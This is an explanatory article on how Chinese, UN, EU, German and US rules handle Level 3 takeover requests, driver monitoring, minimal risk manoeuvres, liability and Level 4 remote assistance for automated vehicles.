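An update can change where the system works or what its warnings look like, so it makes sense to explain the system again afterwards. The 30-day rule is more useful if the count begins at the last use, because it then applies to people who may have forgotten something, such as a family that uses the system only on holiday. If the count begins at the last confirmation, a daily commuter has to tap through the same screens about twelve times a year and will soon stop reading them.

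Article 102 of the draft law would require manufacturers, importers or their agents to train the vehicle's owners and managers and to supply manuals and videos that cover emergencies. But the fallback user may be neither. An owner's son who borrows the car might never have seen the videos, so instruction on the car's screen is more likely to reach him.

California's 2018 rules for deploying automated vehicles require the manufacturer to have a plan for educating users. They let the manufacturer decide more of the plan's content than the Chinese drafts do.

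### How does the car judge whether the person is ready?

A fallback user is allowed to look away from the road, so the car cannot judge readiness by where they are looking, as a Level 2 car can. Instead, it has to distinguish someone busy with an email from someone who is asleep or has moved to another seat.

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to begin a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt. The car must also regard the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of alertness within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the signs are missing, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning has no effect, the car must begin a takeover request within 15 seconds.

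Suppose the commuter falls asleep right after giving the last of those signs. In the slowest permitted case, the car takes 30 seconds to detect this, warns for 15 seconds and then requests a takeover for 10 seconds. It travels about 1.8 kilometres in those 55 seconds, and another 139 metres while stopping. A camera that detects closed eyes should react much sooner. The system also drives competently throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something happens that the car cannot handle by itself.

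China's 30-second check with two indicators looks similar to the check in Regulation No. 157, which requires evidence that the driver is ready. But the examples that the drafter Sun Hang gave to Xinhua, closed eyes and a lowered head, are signs that a person is not ready. The difference could matter when dark sunglasses hide a driver's eyes from the camera. Regulation No. 157 requires a warning when the car can monitor fewer than two signs. A Chinese system that only checked for closed eyes might detect no problem, unless the standard also specifies how to treat missing data.

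A lowered head is also an awkward indicator because people lower their heads to read. iChongqing, a news site in the city where Changan's Level 3 car is on the road, describes Level 3 as permitting "limited hands-off and eyes-off" travel. A monitor that interrupted everyone who looked down would take away much of that benefit. Combining a lowered head with a second sign presumably helps the car tell reading from sleeping.

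| | Regulation No. 157, while the system drives | Regulation No. 157, at takeover | China, Level 3 monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | request after more than 1 s out of the seat | driver in position | checked |
| Belt | request if unfastened | no separate test | checked |
| Eyes and head | may supply the signs of availability | gaze or head movement must show attention | closed eyes and lowered head given as examples |
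| Hands | may be off the wheel | on the wheel | not among the published examples |

Regulation No. 185 also uses gaze. A May 2026 correction to its draft, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, concerned a paragraph on gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task. That area presumably includes the mirrors as well as the road ahead. A broader rule needs this kind of flexibility because a person taking over at a city junction may have to look left and right before looking forward.

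### What happens during the request?

Before a planned event, such as the commuter's exit, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to request a driver takeover early enough that it could stop in time if nobody responded. At 120 km/h, the table above implies a request at least 472 metres before the point where the system can no longer drive. An unplanned event triggers the request as soon as the car detects it.

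The request must begin with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel, such as a tug of the belt or a pulse of the brakes. 芝能汽车 describes the Chinese escalation differently, with a visual prompt on the instrument panel first and sound and vibration added within four seconds. If the standard allows a visual-only start, a user looking at a phone could miss the request for the first 133 metres of travel. The June draft's general rule that alerts must be noticeable may rule out such a start.

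Under Regulation No. 157, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre. 芝能汽车 reports that China sets a comparable minimum, at least in the draft, for Level 3 on motorways and urban expressways. Under that draft, a request that ends because the manoeuvre has begun must have lasted at least ten seconds.

According to the blog, many news reports left out the restriction to fast roads. At 50 km/h on a city street, a car covers 139 metres in ten seconds and may pass through a junction before its user is ready to drive. A Level 3 system for such streets comes under China's general requirements and, in countries that apply it, Regulation No. 185. Its manufacturer will have to show that the time the system allows for taking over suits the roads where it operates.

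The ten seconds restrict the car and do not entitle the user to delay taking over. iChongqing reports that Chinese technical standards call for the user to resume driving immediately when asked, and German law calls for it without undue delay. A person who could have taken over after three seconds but waited nine may have broken a duty, even though the car had not yet begun to stop.

The car also cannot rely on having ten seconds before it reaches a hazard. At 120 km/h, the 130-metre detection range discussed earlier gives it 3.9 seconds before it reaches a stationary lorry. Someone absorbed in a film might not have taken the wheel by then. At Level 3, the car therefore has to brake for the lorry itself rather than rely on the person as an emergency backup. A takeover request works only for problems that the system can foresee or handle for a while.

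Level 3 cars in the EU must meet these limits because EU type-approval law applies Regulation No. 157 to them. The European Commission's own rules for driverless vehicles set no takeover time.

A company selling a Level 3 car in the United States could set the takeover warning at five seconds, or three, without breaking a federal standard. NHTSA could act afterwards if the short warning amounted to a safety defect.

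### Taking over on purpose or by accident

The car has to hand over control when the driver deliberately takes over, without mistaking every touch of the steering wheel for a takeover. A driver reaching for a coffee may knock the wheel with a knee, and one who wakes with a start may grab it and pull.

Under Regulation No. 157, the driver's steering overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration. The driver can also switch the system off with the button that activated it, but the design must guard against accidental presses, for example by requiring a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the button switches the system off.

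Pressing the brake harder than the system does slows the car more, but the system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If the driver isn't holding it, a firm press on either pedal starts a takeover request. So if a driver typing on a laptop with both hands accidentally presses the accelerator firmly, the car keeps steering and signals the driver to take over.

During a takeover request, the driver can complete the handover by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The car may confirm this from the driver's gaze towards the road or mirrors, or from a driving-related head movement. This check filters out a drowsy driver who is merely holding the wheel, but it cannot establish that an attentive driver has noticed a particular hazard, such as a motorcycle in the next lane.

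The system may also briefly resist the driver. Regulation No. 157 permits the car to weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a swerve towards a lorry alongside. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the handover until the danger has passed, because a frightened user could otherwise cancel the braking needed to avoid a crash.

The original version of Regulation No. 157 bars the car from switching automatically after a handover to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. Otherwise, a driver who thought they had taken over might be supervising a Level 2 system without knowing it. The car may briefly give some steering support and reduce it gradually to make the change less abrupt.

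China's published account of its standard is more specific about the signals that show whether the system is on than about how a driver overrides it. Those signals may matter more to drivers than the exact force needed to turn the wheel, because an ambiguous display can leave people in the same car disagreeing about who is driving.

### What if nobody responds?

The car now begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. Regulation No. 157 sets a target of braking no harder than 4 m/s², except for very short pulses that warn the driver and cases of severe failure. 芝能汽车 gives the same limit for China. At 4 m/s², a stop from 120 km/h takes 8.3 seconds. This is firm braking, but an attentive driver behind should be able to cope with it.

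Regulation No. 157 requires the hazard lights to come on when the manoeuvre begins. The earlier Chinese draft that EVMagz described also required hazard lights, along with alerts by sound, light or touch until the vehicle reached a safe state. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. If they don't, the system switches off once the car has stopped, and the car must not move again until a person acts. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver cannot use the system again until they next start the car.

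Accounts of China's rule disagree slightly about where the car must stop. Ji Xuehong, the academic cited earlier on liability, told 经济参考报 that the standard requires the car to stop at the side of the road, not in the middle. Sun described the roadside as the aim for a Level 3 car. Caixin Global's *China raises safety bar for Level 3 autonomous cars* (2026) reported that under the February draft the system can move the car to a place where it does not obstruct traffic. According to 芝能汽车, the car pulls over if it can change lanes.

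The conditional version is the most plausible, because forcing a car to move over would sometimes be more dangerous than letting it stop where it is. A car in the left lane of a busy motorway might find no gap on its right, a tunnel may have no hard shoulder, and a camera fault could leave the car unable to see whether the next lane is clear.

Regulation No. 157 originally had the car slow down within its lane, and the amended version lets suitable systems change lanes as part of the manoeuvre. A car can therefore still stop in a live lane under both sets of rules. China wants manufacturers to avoid this where they can, because a stationary car on a fast road is dangerous.

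The car may skip the ten-second wait in a few cases. Under Regulation No. 157, it may start a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. If a collision is imminent, it must start an emergency manoeuvre immediately, whether or not a takeover request is under way.

In China, according to 芝能汽车, the system must move to a minimal risk state by itself and raise an alarm if a sensor breaks, its positioning drifts or its computer fails. The blog does not explain whether the ten-second wait still applies in these cases. It would make little sense if the computer that has to drive during the wait has failed. EVMagz also reported that the draft required the manoeuvre if a driver was physically unable to take control, for example after a heart attack.

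### Can people take over safely in ten seconds?

Most people can get their hands on the wheel in much less than ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in that time.

Mean takeover times in individual studies ranged from less than a second to nearly 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been doing a visual task or holding a device.

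Those findings support the requirement for more than a visual warning. They also show a gap in Regulation No. 157, which requires the built-in screen to shut off during a takeover request, because the car cannot shut off a phone in the user's hand. And they suggest that laboratory tests make the system look better than it would in ordinary use, since a volunteer may be on a second or third takeover while an owner may go for weeks without an unexpected request.

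In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control, sometimes while reading, and let them take as long as they needed. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car following the timetable at the start of this section would be stationary after 18.3 seconds. The slowest driver would not have taken over by then, which shows why the car must be able to stop by itself.

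A quick takeover can be worse than a slow one. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. With less time, the drivers decided and reacted faster but generally drove worse. A regulation that rewarded manufacturers for short takeover times would therefore rely on a poor measure of takeover quality.

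In a 2016 simulator study by German insurers' accident researchers and the Technical University of Braunschweig, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds of a request to take over. They had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after six to seven seconds, and had switched the system off after seven to eight. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of them to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 400 to 500 metres. Many of them therefore drove for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going.

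Their steering may take longer still to settle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A car at 120 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time. The drivers steered less steadily than normal during this period, but they were not necessarily about to leave the road.

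The experiments are old for this technology, and most took place in simulators, where nobody could get hurt and the volunteers knew that something was likely to happen. The simulator study by Johnson, Engström and colleagues, described earlier, is from 2025, but its volunteers were already driving when the danger appeared. Someone who had been reading five seconds before would know even less about what was happening on the road.

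The ten-second minimum is a reasonable time for getting the person's attention, but it is short for them to regain an understanding of the traffic. If the user does nothing, the car at least makes a controlled stop. The person most at risk may be the eager user who grabs the wheel after two seconds, because the system treats a hand on the wheel and a glance at the road as signs of readiness and stops driving.

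A manufacturer could reduce the risk without waiting for regulators. It could design the system to request a takeover much earlier before a motorway exit, show the surrounding traffic on the display during the request, or keep its collision protection active for the first half-minute after the handover. Regulation No. 157 already prevents the handover from switching off ordinary safety systems such as automatic emergency braking.

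### Who answers for what in China?

For the same few seconds of driving, one party may be fined under traffic law and another may have to compensate the injured person under civil law.

China's current traffic law still holds the driver primarily responsible, as 芝能汽车 points out. The draft revision would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences, but only those committed while the automated function was active. Ordinary rules would apply at all other times, according to the *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial guide to the bill.

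If the commuter's car breaks the speed limit six seconds into a takeover request, the function is still active, so under Article 97 of the draft the manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation. The same should be true during the minimal risk manoeuvre, because the system is still driving. If the company claims that the automated function had nothing to do with the offence, it must prove this, perhaps with data showing that the user had pressed the accelerator. Once the commuter has taken over, they are responsible for any further speeding offence.

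Ji's claim that responsibility passes to the driver after ten seconds is therefore also hard to reconcile with the draft law. 芝能汽车 repeats the claim in its closing list, although it correctly explains earlier that the standard does not govern compensation. A civil court could still find a user at fault for failing to respond, but it would not have to treat responsibility as passing automatically after ten seconds.

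The draft law's provisions on crashes mostly cover investigation and insurance. Article 98 would let the police obtain the vehicle's data and require the manufacturer or importer to cooperate. Article 99 would extend compulsory liability insurance to automated vehicles, under detailed rules that the State Council has yet to write. Article 101 would let authorities suspend or ban a risky function and order a recall, for example if records showed that many users of one model were taking over too late.

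Until the law changes, judges can refer to the Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026, which leaves compensation to existing law. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises Article 11 of the opinion as allowing the injured person to claim from the vehicle's producer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Courts may also require manufacturers, operators and others who hold the data to produce complete records of the event when needed to establish the cause.

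A late takeover request could be such a defect. If the car detected that its lane was closed but asked the commuter to take over only two seconds before reaching the barrier, the injured person could argue that even a careful user would not have had a fair chance to avoid the crash. The manufacturer could still be at fault even if the commuter was holding the wheel at the moment of impact.

The opinion has separate rules for driver assistance. If a driver's mistake and a vehicle defect together cause a crash, the injured person may pursue both the driver and the producer or seller. The opinion also provides remedies for misleading claims about a car's level of automation. A buyer who watched a film at the wheel because a salesperson had presented a Level 2 car as self-driving may therefore have a claim, even though the buyer was legally the driver throughout.

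Some cities have acted ahead of national law. According to 芝能汽车, Beijing began a trial in March 2026 that compensates victims first, whether a person or a machine was driving. In Shenzhen's special economic zone, the vehicle's owner or manager pays compensation when there is no driver, which is of little help to a Level 3 commuter sitting behind the wheel.

### Germany and California

Germany's Road Traffic Act gives the person behind the wheel a larger role. Someone who activates a Level 3 system and uses it as intended remains the driver even while the system steers. They must take over when the system issues a request, and also when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that it can no longer work properly. A user who ignored thick smoke ahead because the car had not yet issued a request could be at fault.

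In Germany, a fine for a traffic offence generally requires intent or negligence, so the driver is not automatically guilty of everything the car does. If the system misread a speed limit while the commuter was reading an email, as the law allowed, the commuter would have a strong defence. That defence would be much weaker if they had kept reading for eight seconds during a takeover request.

An injured person in Germany can claim compensation without first resolving that question. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for most crashes without proof of fault, and the compulsory insurer pays. The driver is liable too unless they can show they were not at fault. Since 2017, this liability has been capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event when an automated function caused the damage, twice the ordinary limit. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money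 from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

Those claims may become easier under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows a court to presume a defect in some cases, including when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer that cannot produce its takeover records may therefore be worse off than one that discloses unfavourable records.

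California treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator. Under the state's Vehicle Code, a system that detects a failure must alert the operator and require them to take over, or be able to bring the car to a complete stop if they don't. The code doesn't specify how many seconds any of these steps may take.

In June 2023, the DMV gave Mercedes-Benz the state's first Level 3 permit, which covered daylight use on selected highways at up to 40 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 179 metres in ten seconds. Under the definition of the operator, the user would apparently receive the ticket for speeding, whether it happened before or after a handover. In a claim for damages, a jury could still find that the user had acted reasonably and that the manufacturer had not.

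| Moment | China, draft law: traffic offence | Germany: traffic offence | California: operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System driving normally | manufacturer or importer | driver, if at fault | person in the driver's seat |
| Takeover request under way | manufacturer or importer | driver, if at fault, including for a slow response | person in the driver's seat |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | manufacturer or importer | driver, if at fault | person in the driver's seat |
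| After the takeover | driver | driver, if at fault | person in the driver's seat |

The Chinese draft law draws the sharpest line between the manufacturer's responsibility and the driver's, so the moment of handover matters financially to the manufacturer. A company that expected an offence or a crash would benefit if the system switched off just beforehand. Technical rules that make the car confirm a real takeover reduce that incentive, and the recorder makes such a switch-off easier to detect. For traffic offences, the draft law has no equivalent of the 30-second margin in NHTSA's crash reports, so a dispute about a handover one second before the car ran a red light would depend on the recorder's timestamp.

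## What happens when nobody in the vehicle can take over?

If the roof lidar on a driverless taxi begins to fail while it is carrying a passenger across a city at 50 km/h, the taxi can't prompt someone in the driver's seat to take over, as a Level 3 car could. It must detect the fault, slow down, choose a place to stop and get there using the sensors that still work.

Annex C of GB 44721-2026 contains China's additional requirements for Level 4. Most published details come from the February and June drafts, so the Chinese requirements below are from those drafts unless stated otherwise.

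### Noticing the fault and slowing down

A dirty sensor is more dangerous than a dead one, which is easy to detect because it sends nothing. The dirty sensor may keep sending data that contain fewer distant objects, which looks much like an empty road. The taxi can detect this by comparing the lidar with its cameras and radar. If the cameras keep detecting parked cars that the lidar does not, one of them is not working properly.

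Suppose the lidar's useful range has shrunk to 15 metres and the taxi's other sensors are no longer reliable beyond that distance. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the taxi needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It would have to slow to 36 km/h to be able to stop within 15 metres.

The rules set few numerical requirements for this step. The draft UN text set no quantitative performance requirements, Sidley notes, and most of China's figures were for Level 3. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how much sensor capability its taxi can lose before the trip must end, and justify that decision in its safety case.

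Inspectors can check the claim by causing faults on purpose. In IT时报's *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* (2026), Momenta described how Germany's KBA reviewed its application to test Level 4 vehicles. The KBA first read documents on the system's architecture, test plan and safety measures. It then tested the vehicle on a track and on the road, which included triggering the minimal risk manoeuvre, injecting faults into the steering and speed control, and making emergency stops. The review was for a test permit, which is easier to get than type approval, but the same method would suit China's confirmatory tests.

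A fault like this may also matter for the post-sale monitoring that the UN texts require. In May 2026 SAE International proposed guidance on when a loss of capability counts as an unreasonable risk. Under the wording recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that depends on how often the problem occurs and how severe it is. A muddy lidar would probably not qualify if it affected one vehicle, but probably would if it happened in 200 taxis after every rainstorm.

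### Choosing where to stop

The taxi could stop where it is in a lane of moving traffic, pull into a bus lay-by 60 metres ahead, or continue 400 metres to a quiet side street. At 20 km/h, reaching the side street would take 72 seconds, and the taxi would be driving with impaired sensors all that time.

Drafter Sun Hang told Xinhua that China's standard aims for a Level 4 vehicle to reach a safe area, not just the roadside as at Level 3. The difference is sensible because a Level 3 car has an adult in the driver's seat who can usually move it afterwards. Reaching a safe area is not an absolute duty, though, and a taxi that has lost most of its sensors may be right to stop in its lane.

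Under the EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, a taxi that has to stop must do so in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. This prevents a taxi with a failing lidar from repeatedly stopping and restarting as the signal comes and goes.

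The UN texts call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026 the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table in each text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new term is more accurate because stopping can reduce the risk without making it minimal, as when a taxi with impaired sensors stops in a tunnel.

For a function with no fallback user (ADSF-2), this is the only fallback. The drafters had not fully worked out how reaching that condition should differ for functions that do have a fallback user. A paper from their spring session recommended deleting an explanation of the difference and leaving the issue to the next phase of work. Early applicants will therefore have to make their own case for what the difference should be.

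No US federal standard specifies where a driverless taxi must stop if its system fails. California and Texas both require a driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition in that case, but they largely let the company decide where it stops.

### What happens to the passengers?

A passenger whose taxi slows and turns into a side street needs to know that this is deliberate. The EU's 2022 text requires the vehicle to signal the manoeuvre to its occupants and other road users. Passengers must also be able to request a stop and speak to an operator. According to Sidley, China's consultation draft included responding to passengers' requests among the permitted uses of remote assistance, so someone who felt ill could call for help even if the taxi was working normally.

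Braking can injure passengers too, especially in shuttles where people stand. For vehicles with standing passengers, the June approval draft limited deceleration to 2.4 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. The jerk limit means braking must take about half a second to reach the maximum deceleration, which gives people time to tighten their grip.

A shuttle that brakes gently enough to meet both limits needs about 28 metres to stop from 40 km/h, ignoring any delay before it reacts, while a taxi braking at 5 m/s² needs about 12. To stop within 12 metres, the shuttle would have to be travelling at about 26 km/h. The limits therefore make sense only if the shuttle also drives more slowly or keeps a larger gap. If a child runs into the road, the system should presumably brake harder, even though a passenger may fall, and a manufacturer needs to check whether the issued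 text allows this.

### Who may help from a distance?

A person in a control centre can monitor the taxi, assist it or drive it remotely. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes, distinguishes these three activities and permits remote driving only under very limited conditions. The regimes differ mainly over remote driving.

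China's approval draft did not let a Level 4 system rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task, according to Global China EV's *LiDAR mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*. A remote assistant could tell a taxi that the road ahead is closed, for example, but the taxi would plan and drive the detour itself. The consultation draft allowed such help after collisions and malfunctions, and set requirements for monitoring the connection and managing the exchange of information.

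A rule like this protects the passenger when the connection fails. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay in the video means the taxi is 7 metres ahead of where the remote assistant sees it. If the connection drops altogether, a taxi that relied on the assistant only for advice could still stop by itself, whereas one that relied on the assistant for steering would have no driver.

The EU's rules are more specific about what a helper may do. They define an on-board operator and a remote intervention operator, who may do the same tasks from outside the vehicle if it is safe. The system does all the driving, but either operator may ask it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, or may confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes at a standstill. After the taxi has stopped, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using its remaining capabilities. In the failing-lidar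 case, the taxi could stop in the lane first and then move slowly into the lay-by.

The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original UN texts did not address and left for later. A company can still use it, but an authority has little to judge it by beyond the texts' general safety requirements.

| Rules | Remote advice | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| China, approval draft of GB 44721 | allowed | the system may not depend on it |
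| Chongqing, local regulations | remote safety officers | takeover through a cloud platform |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | left for later work | left for later work |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, 2022 text | allowed, with listed tasks | not allowed |
| California, driverless testing | allowed | allowed if the operator has the right licence |

Chongqing's regulations, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly include a safety officer taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. That need not conflict with the national standard. The taxi must be able to reach a safe state alone, and an officer may then drive it away. A company would have a problem only if its taxi could not stop safely without the officer. Germany also regulates remote driving separately from automated driving, and has had a trial regulation for remotely driven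 vehicles since December 2025.

In the United States, much of the detailed guidance on remote staff comes from the industry. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants. California requires a licence for the remote operator of a driverless test vehicle and a communication link to the vehicle, but no federal rule requires either.

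### With and without a steering wheel

If a Level 4 vehicle has manual controls, somebody can drive it away after it stops in a lay-by. But the system cannot rely on anyone on board to take over, because the only occupant may be drunk, asleep or too young to drive.

Sidley reports that China's consultation draft would have let a driver or designated fallback user in the driver's seat take control. This is useful in a private car, whose owner may want to drive the last stretch after a sensor fails, but a taxi company would want to keep passengers from doing the same. EU rules would allow such a handover only after the vehicle had stopped.

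If remote help cannot move a taxi that has no steering wheel, the company must send a crew or a tow truck, and the taxi stays where its system stopped it until they arrive. The system therefore needs to be better at choosing where to stop than one in a taxi with manual controls, which a passing police officer could drive to the kerb. The general rules on minimal risk do not spell out this difference, so an inspector should look for it in the safety case.

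### Police officers and fire crews

If a fire engine approached from behind while the taxi was stopped in the lane, a human driver would hear the siren and move, onto the pavement if necessary.

According to EVMagz, an earlier Chinese draft required Level 4 vehicles to yield to police, fire and other emergency services and to be able to communicate with law enforcement. The UN guidance goes into more detail. A British proposal from April 2026 would have the system detect and respond to "road safety agents", who might give instructions through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. The agents could tell the taxi to pull over, move out of the way, avoid a road or stay behind another vehicle.

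The proposal allows for the possibility that the driving system cannot do all this alone. A system with a fallback user could hand over to that person. Otherwise, the manufacturer could rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle. An officer could not drive a taxi without controls, so its manufacturer would have to rely on the other methods.

California has concentrated on giving emergency workers someone to talk to. Assembly Bill 1777 requires a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice link in the vehicle. Emergency officials may also message the company to close an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. Drafts of the DMV's new permit rules added a 30-second limit for answering calls from first responders. Texas requires companies to file a plan explaining how emergency workers should deal with the vehicle.

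The two-minute limit is strict for a company, but two minutes is still a long time for a fire crew to wait. The voice link helps only if a firefighter has time to stand beside the taxi and use it. It is much better for the taxi to yield to the siren in the first place, which is why the Chinese and UN drafts require the driving system to do so.

### When many taxis stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and on busy streets, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

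Waymo explained that its taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that they have understood the situation. The taxis had working sensors and got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a queue formed, and some taxis waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it would give its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

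China's ban on relying on remote assistance is hard to apply to this case. The taxis were still performing the driving task and didn't need a remote worker to steer or brake, but they depended on one to continue the trip. A strict inspector could ask the company to show that a taxi can clear the junction if no answer arrives, while a lenient one could accept a stationary taxi as safe. The EU rules build in a wait for an operator's confirmation, but the system still has to choose a safe place to stop.

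The UN draft covers the effect on other road users in a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Britain proposed guidance clarifying that ordinary behaviour, such as slowing for a light or waiting to turn across traffic, does not breach this rule. A taxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes presumably would breach it.

How long a vehicle waits for help also depends on how many people are answering requests. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 taxis, or about one for every 43. If every taxi needed help at the same moment and each request took a minute to answer, the last taxi would wait 43 minutes, compared with three minutes if there were one assistant for every three taxis.

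Chinese cities set minimum ratios of remote staff to vehicles, but the national standard does not, as far as its published summaries show. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) required safety staff on board most automated vehicles but let driverless taxis use remote monitoring, with at least one person for every three vehicles. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, sets the same minimum in its September 2026 rules.

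Shanghai's measures of October 2026 are stricter. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or as few as one for every three vehicles with approval. A fleet of 300 taxis would need 300 officers on duty by default and at least 100 with approval, compared with seven at Waymo's ratio. The comparison is rough, because a Chinese safety officer watches over vehicles and may have to intervene, whereas Waymo's assistants answer questions. At one officer per taxi, removing the driver saves little labour, so companies in Shanghai have a strong reason to seek approval for the lower ratio.

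Shanghai also has a rule that would cover the taxi with the failed lidar. If a driverless test or demonstration vehicle cannot move, it must carry out a minimal risk response, and the company must dispatch staff within 15 minutes. It is unclear from the English summary whether staff must also arrive within that time, which matters more to the drivers stuck behind the taxi. In a blackout, the staff would have to travel through the same jammed streets, so a company that kept all its crews at one depot might struggle to meet either deadline.

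The 15-minute rule may also apply to paid services. The city's consultation draft defined "testing and demonstration" to include commercial operation as well as trials, so paid services must meet the rule if the final measures kept that definition. The draft also provided for a public platform to collect data from the vehicles and monitor them, so the authorities would not have to rely on a company's own account of how long its taxi had blocked a lane.

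### Why is the Chinese text shorter for Level 4?

The consultation draft had shorter and less strict rules for Level 4 vehicles than for Level 3 cars, as Sidley observed, even though Level 4 vehicles have less human backup. The outline of the issued standard does not contradict this.

One likely reason is that the Level 3 drafters could copy from UN Regulation No. 157, which already set speeds, distances and takeover times for motorways, where traffic moves in one direction and pedestrians are rare. No comparable rule existed for Level 4 in cities. The annex also has to cover a lorry on a motorway, a taxi downtown and a shuttle with standing passengers, and few numbers would suit all three.

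Much of the Level 3 text also concerns the driver. It can set time limits for an unfastened seat belt, closed eyes and ignored warnings. A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat doesn't need these limits.

The safety case fills part of the gap. Momenta told IT时报 that it must argue systematically that it meets each technical requirement in Annexes A, B and C. A company may therefore have to write a long chapter on one short sentence in Annex C about reaching a safe area, with tests of failed sensors, blocked lanes and lost connections. The same article reports that companies must update the safety case when they enlarge a fleet, enter a new district or change the software. If inspectors apply this strictly, a company that grows from 50 taxis to 1,000 would have to show that its remote staff can still keep up.

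These are good reasons not to write a fixed sensor range or stopping place into a national standard. They are weaker reasons to leave out operating limits. Whatever sensors a taxi uses, a standard could set, in minutes or ratios, how long a passenger may wait for an answer, how many vehicles one person may look after and how soon a crew must reach a stranded taxi. California and Shanghai have both set such limits. In China they can still differ between cities, although a blocked fire engine is the same problem in every city.
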